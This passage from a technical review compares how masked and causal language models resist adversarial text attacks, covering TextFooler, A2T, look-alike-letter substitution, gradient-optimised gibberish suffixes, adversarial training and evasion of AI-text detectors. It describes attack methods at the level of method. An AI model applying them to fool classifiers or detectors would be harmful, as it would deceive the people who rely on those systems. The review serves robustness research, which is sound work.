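They explain the poor result for Qwen2.5 partly by its objective, arguing that masked models depend on nearby words, so an attack disturbs only a few directions. OPT doesn't fit this explanation because it is causal and gains nearly as much as RoBERTa, though it loses six points on clean text. BERT and RoBERTa share an objective but differ from each other more than RoBERTa and OPT do. Removing three directions instead of one raised Qwen2.5's accuracy under TextFooler to 13.2%, so the best number to remove seems to vary by model.

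The scores before the defence are more direct evidence about the effect of the pretraining objective. With ordinary fine-tuning, all four models scored between 4.6% and 6.3% under TextFooler, so the two causal models were within two points of the two masked ones.

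## GPT-2 and Pythia as classifiers under attack

OPT and Qwen2.5 were about as easy to fool as BERT and RoBERTa, which is a little surprising because a causal classifier has to read a text differently from a masked one.

### Reading the label from the last token

As *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) points out, only the last token in a causal model has access to the whole input. Developers therefore usually attach the new output layer there. With $h_T$ for the final vector of the last of $T$ tokens, and $W$ for a matrix with a row for each label, the classifier computes

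$$p(\cdot\mid x)=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh_T).$$

For two labels, the smallest GPT-2 needs as many new weights as BERT-Base.

Averaging the vectors of all the tokens also works. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) compared this with using the last token on Llama-3.2-3B, a causal model from Meta. On two datasets, the last token gave F1 scores of 85.3 and 86.6, and the average gave 86.4 and 85.1. BERT's method, with a new classification token at the start of the text, scored only 30.1 and 0. In a causal model, a token at the start has no access to the text that follows, so its vector is the same for every text, however long the training lasts. This is a simpler explanation for the low scores than the one the study gives, which is too little training.

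### Does the position of an edit matter more?

In GPT-2, an edit to the text changes only the vectors from the edit onward, while in BERT it can change all of them. An edit's position might therefore matter more in a causal classifier like GPT-2, but it isn't obvious whether the start or the end of the text would be more vulnerable.

Early edits have more ways to reach the final vector. Information in a causal model can stay in place or move right from one layer to the next, but it never moves left. In a network with $L$ layers, the number of routes from position $i$ to the last token is

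$$\binom{T-i+L-1}{L-1}.$$

In the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, a 20-token text has about 55 million routes from the first token and one from the last. But the last token's single route is the most direct, and no later words can correct damage done there. In BERT, every word has the same number of routes to the classification token.

How much each route carries depends on the trained weights. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) found that four causal models gave extra weight to the most recent and the earliest words when predicting the next one. *Causal2Vec* (2025) added irrelevant text to the end of inputs for Mistral-7B, a causal model used to turn texts into vectors. Performance fell by 6.15 points when the last token supplied the vector, and by 4.90 with a method designed to rely less on that token. Neither study tested classifiers under attack.

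Neerudu, Oota and colleagues (2023) ran the closest available test in *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models*. They removed the first or last word of each text and measured what percentage of their clean score BERT-Base and GPT-2 kept. The table gives these percentages for six GLUE tasks.

| Task | BERT, first word removed | BERT, last word removed | GPT-2, first word removed | GPT-2, last word removed |
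|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA, judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 48 | 34 | 75 | 45 |
| SST-2 | 98 | 100 | 97 | 99 |
| MRPC | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| STS-B, rating the similarity of two sentences | 98 | 84 | 93 | 83 |
| QQP | 99 | 95 | 98 | 96 |
| QNLI | 97 | 97 | 98 | 98 |

If position mattered more in GPT-2, its two columns should differ more than BERT's. They clearly do only on CoLA, where removing a word often changes the correct answer. On STS-B and QQP, they differ less. So the hypothesis has little support so far. A better test would run the same attack on both models, once with edits allowed only in the first third of each text and once only in the last third.

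### GPT-2 as the "most robust" model

Neerudu and colleagues applied eight kinds of random change to the text and concluded that GPT-2 was more robust than BERT and T5. Some of this advantage comes from GPT-2 being worse at the tasks, because accuracy that is already close to chance has little room to fall. On RTE, a small entailment test where guessing gives 50%, GPT-2's clean accuracy was 56.7%. It kept 101% of that score with the nouns removed, while BERT fell from 64.1% to about 54%.

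The MRPC results have a similar problem. When the program replaced each character with 10% probability, GPT-2's score fell from 72% to 70%, keeping 97% of its original value, while BERT's fell from 83% to 36%, keeping only 43%. About two thirds of the pairs in MRPC are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "paraphrase" scores about 67%, and one that never does scores about 33%. Both models' answers may have largely stopped depending on the damaged sentences, with GPT-2 defaulting to "paraphrase" and BERT to "not a paraphrase."

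SST-2 is a better comparison because the clean scores are close (93.5% for BERT and 91.3% for GPT-2). Under the same character changes, BERT kept 84% of its clean score and GPT-2 kept 86%.

### Ten models that detect biased text

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten models to detect gender bias, political bias and hate speech, then attacked them with TextFooler and A2T, which both search for damaging edits. A2T is a white-box attack that uses gradients to rank the words and takes its substitutes from the same kind of word vectors as TextFooler. Each classifier learned its task from only 600 labelled texts, so accuracy on clean text was modest, between 65% and 84%. The table gives attack success rates in percent for gender bias, political bias and hate speech, in that order.

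| Model | Weights | TextFooler | A2T |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 110 million | 61.8; 58.0; 55.9 | 25.4; 36.0; 42.2 |
| BERT-Large | 340 million | 63.5; 62.1; 57.4 | 33.6; 37.9; 40.8 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 125 million | 68.2; 45.3; 49.5 | 24.8; 24.3; 36.7 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 355 million | 73.8; 43.1; 42.0 | 26.9; 28.0; 29.9 |
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 63.0; 56.5; 54.0 | 16.4; 35.0; 38.6 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | 66.1; 46.4; 48.8 | 24.2; 23.6; 33.8 |
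| GPT-2 Large | 762 million | 66.7; 54.8; 49.1 | 25.4; 31.1; 38.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 72.4; 65.2; 51.4 | 29.3; 40.3; 38.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 2 billion | 78.8; 82.4; 52.9 | 36.2; 53.0; 32.4 |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 72.9; 75.2; 44.4 | 29.9; 43.0; 34.8 |

Every clean accuracy in the detailed results is a multiple of 1/600, so Turbal and colleagues probably attacked 600 texts per dataset. If so, each success rate is based on the 400 to 500 texts that the model had classified correctly, and differences between success rates of less than about six percentage points could be due to chance.

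BERT-Base and the smallest GPT-2 are almost the same size, and TextFooler's success rates against them are within two points of each other on all three datasets. A2T's success rate on gender bias was nine points lower against GPT-2 than against BERT-Base, and the gaps on the other two datasets are small. BERT-Base and RoBERTa-Base share a pretraining objective but differ more under TextFooler, whose success rate against RoBERTa is 12.7 points lower on political bias and 6.4 points higher on gender bias.

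The largest models did worst under TextFooler on political bias, but Turbal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, Gemma 2B (from Google) and Phi-2 (from Microsoft) with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small added matrices. The effect of size therefore can't be separated from that of LoRA in the table. Gemma 2B also wasn't always the easiest to fool, since A2T succeeded against it on 32.4% of hate-speech texts, compared with 42.2% for BERT-Base.

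The main experiment tested the effect of earlier training on a related task. Each model first learned one kind of bias from 12,000 texts, then the target task from the usual 600. When BERT-Base learned political bias before gender bias, TextFooler's success rate rose from 61.8% to 77.3%, although clean accuracy hardly changed. The same sequence raised the rate for GPT-2 from 63.0% to 70.8%. BERT-Base's increase was far larger than the gap between the two models. Overall, the success rate rose in 92% of the tests with BERT-Base and 83% of those with GPT-2. Turbal and colleagues suggest that the models forget useful features or learn misleading shortcuts, but the two-stage models also had much more training.

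Their appendix contains another experiment, but its figures aren't reliable. After training on hate speech, BERT kept 30.4% accuracy under TextFooler and GPT-2 only 6.5%, which would make GPT-2 look much weaker. However, BERT's fall from 78.3% to 30.4% is an attack success rate of 61%, and the same table gives 87%. The results for GPT-2 Large are also identical with and without adversarial training, down to the last decimal.

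### Look-alike letters

GPT-2 did better than BERT in *AdvChar*, a study by Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues. Their attack targets systems that show users which words led to a decision. It uses this explanation to rank the words, so it doesn't need the classifier's probabilities. It replaces one letter in the most important word with a similar-looking symbol, such as the Cyrillic "є" in "unєxpected", then continues down the list until the label changes. It stops without success if the explanation's ranking of the words shifts too much. A successful attack changes about two characters on average, and the explanation still looks normal.

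The explanations come from LIME, gradient-based saliency maps, or SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the words. The victim models include ELECTRA, CANINE, FNet and XLM-R. CANINE reads single characters instead of word fragments, FNet replaces attention with a fixed mathematical transform, and XLM-R is a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. Each cell below gives AdvChar's success rate in percent, averaged over the three explanation methods, followed by TextFooler's.

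| Victim | SST-2 | AG News | Yahoo Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 68; 70 | 61; 55 | 60; 47 |
| BERT | 75; 89 | 67; 88 | 66; 80 |
| DistilBERT | 69; 70 | 66; 74 | 65; 67 |
| ELECTRA | 68; 83 | 66; 67 | 64; 59 |
| CANINE | 71; 74 | 69; 72 | 66; 65 |
| FNet | 66; 80 | 63; 73 | 61; 66 |
| XLM-R | 67; 81 | 67; 81 | 65; 73 |

AdvChar fooled GPT-2 six or seven points less often than BERT on each dataset, but FNet, a masked model, had almost the same results as GPT-2. CANINE was among the easier models to fool even though it reads individual characters, so splitting words into fragments can't be the only reason that changed letters fool a classifier.

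The gap between GPT-2 and BERT is much larger under TextFooler, which fooled GPT-2 on 55% of AG News texts and BERT on 88%. This contradicts the earlier result for Raman and colleagues' ordinary classifiers, whose accuracies on the same dataset imply success rates of 71% for GPT-2 and 60% for BERT. The two studies set different limits on the attack and fine-tuned their classifiers separately. The classifiers within Abdukhamidov and colleagues' study may not have had comparable training either, since the paper lists a clean SST-2 accuracy of 97% for DistilBERT and 91% for the larger BERT.

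The altered texts transferred unevenly between models. Of the SST-2 examples that AdvChar made against BERT using SHAP, 56% also fooled DistilBERT and 42% fooled ELECTRA, which both use BERT's vocabulary. Only 26% fooled GPT-2, but even fewer, 21%, fooled XLM-R, a masked model with a different tokenizer. This fits the earlier finding that tokenization affects transfer. FNet is an exception at 48%, although examples from every source fooled it easily.

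A simple filter that converts look-alike symbols back to ordinary letters before tokenization blocks many AdvChar attacks. Abdukhamidov and colleagues found that, with this filter, AdvChar's success rate on SST-2 was 14% against BERT and 22% against GPT-2.

### Pythia at many sizes

None of these studies isolates the effect of size. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) come much closer with Pythia, a family of causal models trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text. They replaced each model's pretraining head with a classification layer, giving models that ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights, and fine-tuned each one on 20,000 examples per task. Four of the tasks were recognising spam, judging IMDB reviews, and picking the more helpful or the more harmless of two conversations. The other two were artificial tasks, checking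 whether two passwords match and whether the first of two words is at least as long as the second.

All the attacks add text instead of replacing words. The main one is a white-box attack that appends ten tokens and uses gradients to improve them over several rounds. The other two are black-box attacks, one of which just tries random tokens. The attacked text looks like a normal email or review followed by gibberish. On the artificial tasks, the instructions tell the model to ignore anything after the second password or word, so the added text can't change the correct answer. For the other tasks, Howe and colleagues checked this by hand on a sample.

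Since Pythia is causal, the added tokens can't change the vectors for the original email, although they could in BERT. Results for these attacks on Pythia therefore can't be compared with results for TextFooler on BERT.

The effect of model size depends on the task. On IMDB, the gradient-guided attack fooled the smallest Pythia almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. On word length, model size made no difference. These results are medians over at least three training runs, so one unusual run is unlikely to explain the pattern.

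Clean accuracy may explain some of the improvement in robustness on IMDB, where clean accuracy rose from 86.1% for the smallest model to 95.5% for the largest. A less accurate model probably classifies more reviews correctly by a narrow margin, and those are easy to overturn. But clean accuracy on word length also rose, from 87.6% to 96.0%, with no gain in robustness. On helpfulness, both the smallest and the largest model scored 60.9% in their worst runs, so many of the correct answers that the attack overturned must have been right by chance.

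### More computation for the attacker

With a few more rounds of search, an attacker can fool a model that withstood a shorter attack. Howe and colleagues describe this with a straight line. If $\rho$ is the attack success rate and $\kappa$ the computation spent on the attack, then roughly

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\log_{10}\kappa+b.$$

Doubling the attacker's computation multiplies the odds of success by $2^a$. If $a$ were 1 and the success rate 10%, doubling would raise the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, and the success rate to about 18%. Each doubling raises the odds less for a model with a smaller $a$.

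Each round takes more computation against a larger model because the attacker has to run the model many times. A round against the largest Pythia takes about 1,500 times as much as one against the smallest. To remove this effect, Howe and colleagues divide the attacker's computation by the computation used for pretraining, which grows with model size in the same proportion. Even after this adjustment, larger Pythia models usually had a smaller $a$ on spam, IMDB, helpfulness and harmlessness. On the two artificial tasks, size hardly changed $a$ under the gradient-guided attack. On spam, however, one of the black-box attacks scaled better against larger models.

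Howe and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models seemed harder to fool on IMDB and harmlessness, but not on spam, and the effect on helpfulness was unclear. Size made less difference than it did for Pythia, partly because the Qwen2.5 models cover a narrower range of sizes. They suspect that Qwen2.5's huge pretraining set, which includes much text written by larger models, also plays a part.

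### Adversarial training at different sizes

To defend a classifier, Howe and colleagues attacked its current version in each round, added 200 altered texts to a growing pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 texts from the pool and the original data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for every model size. Accuracy on ordinary texts stayed the same or improved. RoBERTa, by contrast, lost 15 points of accuracy on IMDB when Dong and colleagues trained it against word substitutions. A model can probably learn to ignore a string of gibberish much more easily than an unusual synonym in the middle of a sentence.

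Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall, because each round requires more. If a large model was harder to fool before adversarial training, its advantage in robustness stayed about the same afterward.

After training on attacks that added text at the end, large Pythia models also resisted most attacks that inserted tokens 90% of the way through, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No size reliably resisted tokens inserted at the start. Causal attention could be the reason, since an early change alters more vectors. But a masked model trained only on attacks at the end might fail in the same way, and Howe and colleagues tested no masked models. They also ran the attack at the start with only one random seed because it takes more compute. When an attacker changes only the end of a text,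 the software can store the vectors for everything before it and reuse them in the next round, but a change at the start means it has to compute them all again.

Howe and colleagues then asked how much an attacker must spend to succeed 2% of the time against a model with a given amount of adversarial training. If $D$ is the defender's computation and $A$ the attacker's, the results for each size roughly follow

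$$A\propto D^{s},\qquad s<1.$$

With $s=0.5$, for example, a defender who used four times as much compute would only double the compute the attacker needs. The attacker has the advantage at every size tested, though the defender uses the compute once and the attacker uses it again for each text. Larger models also raised the compute needed for attack relative to defence. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence might gain the advantage if this trend continues, but they are extrapolating from attacks that add text to a classifier's input.

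### How much size explains

Pythia's results show that size alone can change a causal model's attack success rate by 80 points, though this was for one attack on film reviews and a 1,500-fold increase in weights. The difference between Base and Large models is far smaller. In Turbal and colleagues' results for models without LoRA, TextFooler's average success rate over the three datasets was 59% for BERT-Base and 61% for BERT-Large, 54% and 53% for the two RoBERTa models, and 58%, 54% and 57% for GPT-2 from the smallest version to Large. Turbal and colleagues report that larger models lost less robustness after earlier training on a related task, but this too varied by dataset. After such training, the average success rate of the two attacks against RoBERTa-Large on political bias rose by a third.

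The difference in size between BERT and a much larger causal model could therefore matter a great deal or not at all, depending on the task. Size doesn't explain the conflicting results for GPT-2 and BERT, whose smallest standard versions are almost equally large. TextFooler fooled GPT-2 less often than BERT in one study, more often in another, and about equally often in a third.

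## ModernBERT and Ettin: masked and causal models trained on the same data

Comparing BERT-Base with a GPT-2 of the same size doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, because the two also differ in training text, tokenizer and settings. Newer models have the same problem. For example, ModernBERT, a 2024 masked model that updates BERT's design, has no causal counterpart, and its training text isn't public.

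Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, filled this gap with Ettin, a set of paired models. The two models in a pair share the same number of layers, vector sizes, tokenizer, training text and training schedule. They differ only in that one is a masked model with two-way attention (an encoder) and the other is a causal model with left-only attention (a decoder). The six pairs have 17 million, 32 million, 68 million, 150 million, 400 million and 1 billion weights, although the paper's introduction counts only five pairs. Most pairs trained on about 2 trillion tokens of web pages, code, forum posts, books and scientific papers. The largest trained on a third as much because the team ran out of computing time.

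The training recipe is an open copy of ModernBERT's, so it might favour the masked models. Weller and colleagues address this by showing that both kinds are strong for their size. The 150-million-parameter masked model averages 88.9 on GLUE, against 88.4 for ModernBERT-Base, and the largest causal model averages 59.0 on ten language tasks, against 56.6 for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. The causal models still learn from more than three times as many predictions on the same text, because they predict every token while the masked models predict only 30% of tokens (15% in the last phase).

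### Swapping the objectives

The masked models are better classifiers. On MNLI, an entailment benchmark, they score two to four points higher than causal models of the same size, and the masked model with 400 million parameters (91.3%) beats the causal model with 1 billion (89.9%). The causal models are better at generating text, and the largest averages 59.0 on the language tasks, compared with 50.7 for the largest masked model, which has to write by filling in mask tokens at the end of the text.

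Weller and colleagues then trained each finished model on another 50 billion tokens, using the training objective and attention pattern of its counterpart. The table shows accuracy on MNLI.

| Weights | Masked | Causal | Masked, then causal | Causal, then masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 79.5 | 77.6 | 78.8 | 77.7 |
| 32 million | 83.4 | 80.4 | 82.6 | 80.9 |
| 68 million | 87.0 | 83.9 | 85.8 | 83.9 |
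| 150 million | 89.2 | 85.6 | 86.8 | 85.8 |
| 400 million | 91.3 | 88.2 | 89.4 | 87.6 |

Switching the causal models to masked training barely changed their accuracy. They gained at most half a point, and the 400-million-parameter model lost 0.6. The masked models lost accuracy when they switched to causal training but stayed ahead of the models trained only causally. At every size, the model that started masked and ended causal beat the one that did the reverse. Evidently, 50 billion tokens of training on the second objective, about 2.5% of the original training, can't remove the effect of the first.

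Document search is an exception. Masked training raised the 400-million-parameter causal model's score from 39.9 to 41.4, closing most of the gap with the masked model of the same size, which scored 42.2.

### Causal first, then masked

In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) judged mixed training more favourably. They pretrained 38 models with 210 million, 610 million or 1 billion weights, all on the same sequence of English web texts. Some models were trained with a masked objective, some with a causal one, and some switched from causal to masked partway through.

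Masked pretraining again did better on classification and question answering. The causal models led early in training, until about step 10,000 of 42,000 on classification. They matched or beat the masked models at labelling single words, such as names, and their results depended less on the fine-tuning learning rate. For a fixed amount of training, combining the two objectives worked best. Models that spent the first quarter of their training on the causal objective and the rest on the masked one consistently beat models trained only on the masked one.

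Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also gave finished models 22,000 more steps of masked training, or about 52 billion tokens. The models that had started as causal ended up better than those that had started as masked. In Ettin, models that started as causal still did worse after masked training. The extra training was almost the same length in both studies, but Gisserot-Boukhlef's models had seen only 100 billion tokens before the switch, while most of Ettin's had seen 2 trillion. Weller and colleagues suspect that starting causal helps when training is short because learning from every token matters more then. That seems the most likely explanation, although fine-tuning differed too. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues fine-tuned for at most 1,000 steps of 32 texts, less than a tenth of MNLI's training set, which would favor models that fine-tune easily.

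They fine-tuned every model, including the causal ones, with two-way attention. A pretrained causal model can therefore become a classifier that uses context from both directions, so researchers studying attacks can separate the effect of the pretraining objective from the effect of the classifier's attention direction.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an adversarial test of the Ettin pairs or of Gisserot-Boukhlef's models. Weller and colleagues used the Ettin pairs to study gender bias and found that the masked models chose gender-neutral pronouns more often than their causal counterparts, so the training objective can affect more than accuracy.

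The experiment wouldn't require any pretraining. It could go as follows:

1. Fine-tune both models of all six Ettin pairs on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, AG News and MNLI, with five random seeds each. Every classifier averages the vectors of all tokens, so that the twins don't read their labels from different positions.
2. Fine-tune the causal models a second time with two-way attention.
3. Attack each classifier separately with TextFooler, PWWS and TextBugger, under the same limits on changed words and queries. Run TextFooler again with strict similarity filters, because many of its usual examples are unfair.
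4. Count success only on texts that all the classifiers in the comparison labelled correctly before the attack.

These attacks are old, but the TextAttack library supports few methods from after 2021, as Wang and colleagues noted when they tested their PuRe defence. The attacks' age hardly matters for comparing victim models, as long as each attack runs a new search against each model.

A thousand shared texts per task would be about enough. Suppose the attack fools exactly one of the twins on 30% of the texts, and both or neither on the rest. The standard error of the difference in success rates is then roughly

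$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30}{1000}}\approx 1.7\ \text{points},$$

so the test would usually detect a true gap of five points. The five fine-tuning seeds don't cover the randomness of pretraining, and each Ettin model comes from a single run. The six sizes make up for this to some extent. If the objective made no difference, the same kind of model would win at all six sizes only about 3% of the time.

The masked model in each pair will usually be the more accurate classifier. Counting only examples that both models classify correctly doesn't fully correct for this, because the masked model may also be right by a wider margin on those examples. The Ettin team saved each model 236 times during pretraining, so a tester could compare the finished causal model with an earlier checkpoint of the masked model that has the same clean accuracy.

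Let $s$ be the attack success rate. The first subscript gives the pretraining objective ($C$ for causal, $M$ for masked) and the second gives the attention used in fine-tuning ($1$ for left-only, $2$ for two-way). The gap between the twins is then

$$s_{C,1}-s_{M,2}=\big[s_{C,1}-s_{C,2}\big]+\big[s_{C,2}-s_{M,2}\big].$$

The first bracket measures the effect of reading direction, and the second measures the effect of pretraining on the weights. The second is also slightly affected by the switch to two-way attention, which a causal model has to adapt to during fine-tuning. Ettin's causal-then-masked models are a useful check because they have already trained with two-way attention for 50 billion tokens.

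| Result | Explanation it would favour |
|---|---|
| The twins are about equally easy to fool at every size | Differences between released models come from data, tokenizer, size or fine-tuning |
| One kind wins at all six sizes, with two-way attention and equal clean accuracy | The pretraining objective |
| The gap closes when the causal model gets two-way attention | The direction of reading |
| The gap closes when clean accuracy is equal | Better performance on the task |
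| Success rates change far more from the smallest to the largest pair than within pairs | Size |

More than one of these could be true, and the answer might differ between typos and synonyms. For synonym attacks, my best guess is the first row, because OPT and Qwen2.5 came close to BERT and RoBERTa under TextFooler.

### ModernBERT under attack

Two studies have attacked ModernBERT itself. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) fine-tuned the smaller version to predict which of two long answers to a question people preferred. DeepWordBug, which edits letters, changed the classifier's prediction on 25% of 1,416 test items, and TextFooler changed it on 15.6%.

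These rates don't show that ModernBERT is robust, even though they are lower than the 85% of correct answers that TextFooler overturned in BERT on long film reviews. The classifier was right only about 65% of the time before the attack, compared with 50% for guessing. If the attacks skipped the items it already got wrong, and the percentages still refer to all 1,416 items, then the attacks succeeded on about 38% and 24% of the items it had classified correctly. Jahan and colleagues also don't state what limits they set on the attacks, and strict limits could account for most of the difference from the BERT result.

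They then gave the altered answers to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its accuracy fell by 2.6% of its original value on TextFooler's texts and by 10.7% on DeepWordBug's. These results don't isolate the effect of GPT-4o's causal training objective, because the attacks had searched only for edits that fool ModernBERT, and GPT-4o is also far larger and was not fine-tuned on the task.

In *Modeling the Attack*, Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025) used ModernBERT to detect AI-written text. They trained the detector on the same kinds of alteration they tested, so the results describe a model defended against these attacks. The table shows the share of altered AI texts the detector caught when its threshold allowed false alarms on 1% or 5% of human texts.

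| Alteration | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Deleted letters | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Keyboard typos | 70.0% | 85.4% |
| Synonyms | 69.6% | 88.3% |
| Reordered words | 62.1% | 86.3% |
| Paraphrase | 51.2% | 69.5% |
| Look-alike letters | 43.5% | 74.3% |

Teja and colleagues conclude that this kind of training works against surface noise but fails against rephrasing. Most of the table supports this, since simple letter changes did less harm than paraphrase. Look-alike letters are the exception when false alarms are limited to 1%, but not when they are limited to 5%. The 1% figures are unreliable, though, because the test set contains only a tenth of the dataset's 1,087 human texts. The 1% limit therefore allows about one false alarm, and a single unusual human text could change all the figures at that limit.

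The paper's own defence first converts the text to a standard form, then gives the classifier measures of how much this changed the text, such as the number of edited characters. At the 1% limit, it caught 85.4% of paraphrased texts and 92.1% of texts with look-alike letters.

Teja and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, among others, but tested them only on unaltered text, where BERT and XLNet each detected 88.7% of AI texts at the 1% limit and ModernBERT detected 94.3%. Each study directly attacked only one pretrained model, so their results don't show whether a causal or permutation model would have done better or worse.

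### Masked diffusion and XLNet's objective

Ettin has no permutation model, so it can't be used to test XLNet's objective. The recent models most similar to XLNet are masked diffusion models, which generate text by starting with a row of mask tokens and filling them in over several steps, in no fixed order.

To train one, the program draws a masking rate $r$ between 0 and 1 for each text and hides each token with that probability. The network sees the damaged text $\tilde x$ with two-way attention and predicts the tokens at the hidden positions $M$. As Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, write it, the loss is

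$$-\mathbb{E}_{r}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\left[\frac1r\sum_{i\in M}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid\tilde x)\right].$$

This is BERT's task with a masking rate that varies from almost nothing to almost everything. It is also, less obviously, XLNet's task. In a text of $T$ tokens, the total weight that the loss gives to one particular set of $m$ hidden positions is

$$\int_0^1 r^{m-1}(1-r)^{T-m}\,dr=\frac{(m-1)!\,(T-m)!}{T!}.$$

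There are $T!/(m!\,(T-m)!)$ such sets, so together they have weight $1/m$. Each set contributes $m$ predictions, so every $m$ from 1 to $T$ contributes an average over the hidden tokens, with equal weight. A random factorization order also weights every $m$ equally, because exactly one of its predictions is made with $m$ tokens still hidden, including the target, and both the target and the visible tokens are random. The two objectives are therefore equal on average if each prediction depends only on which tokens are visible and their positions.

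In practice, XLNet skips the early predictions in each order, while a diffusion model often has to predict from very little text. Like BERT, a diffusion model also reads mask tokens and predicts all the hidden tokens in one pass separately, so it has to fill in the text step by step to recover the links between them.

Prabhudesai and colleagues found that diffusion models learn more from repeated text than causal models do. Trained on 100 million tokens, the best causal model reached a validation loss of 3.71 after 50 passes and then got worse. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and was still improving. After a single pass, the causal model's loss was much lower (7.07 against 10.65).

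To find the reason, they trained models to predict one token at a time in several different orders. Models trained with more orders had a lower loss and overfit later, and with 16 orders the results came close to those of diffusion models. Hiding random input tokens from an ordinary left-to-right model didn't help. This is some of the best evidence that models learn something from varied prediction orders, though the experiments used small amounts of text with no adversarial changes.

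In *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Vicentino (2026) made a smaller comparison, training a left-to-right model and a diffusion model for 20,000 steps each on 50 million tokens of simple children's stories. Training took 108 and 113 minutes, respectively. The left-to-right model did best at step 14,000 and then began to overfit, while the diffusion model improved until the end. Of 1,000 stories from the left-to-right model, 99.8% began with "Once". Only 3.3% had a five-word opening that no other story shared, compared with 93.4% of the diffusion model's stories.

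The comparison is less controlled than its subtitle suggests. The diffusion model has 32% more weights, because it needs an extra component that encodes how much of the text is hidden. Vicentino also generated the diffusion model's stories with different sampling settings, including a higher starting temperature, which by itself makes openings more varied. Vicentino trained each model only once. The study included no classification task, so the results don't directly show how either model responds to attacks.

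Prabhudesai's models with 1 and 16 prediction orders have the same design, size and training text. Fine-tuning both as classifiers and attacking each separately would be a closer test of XLNet's central idea than any comparison of XLNet with BERT.
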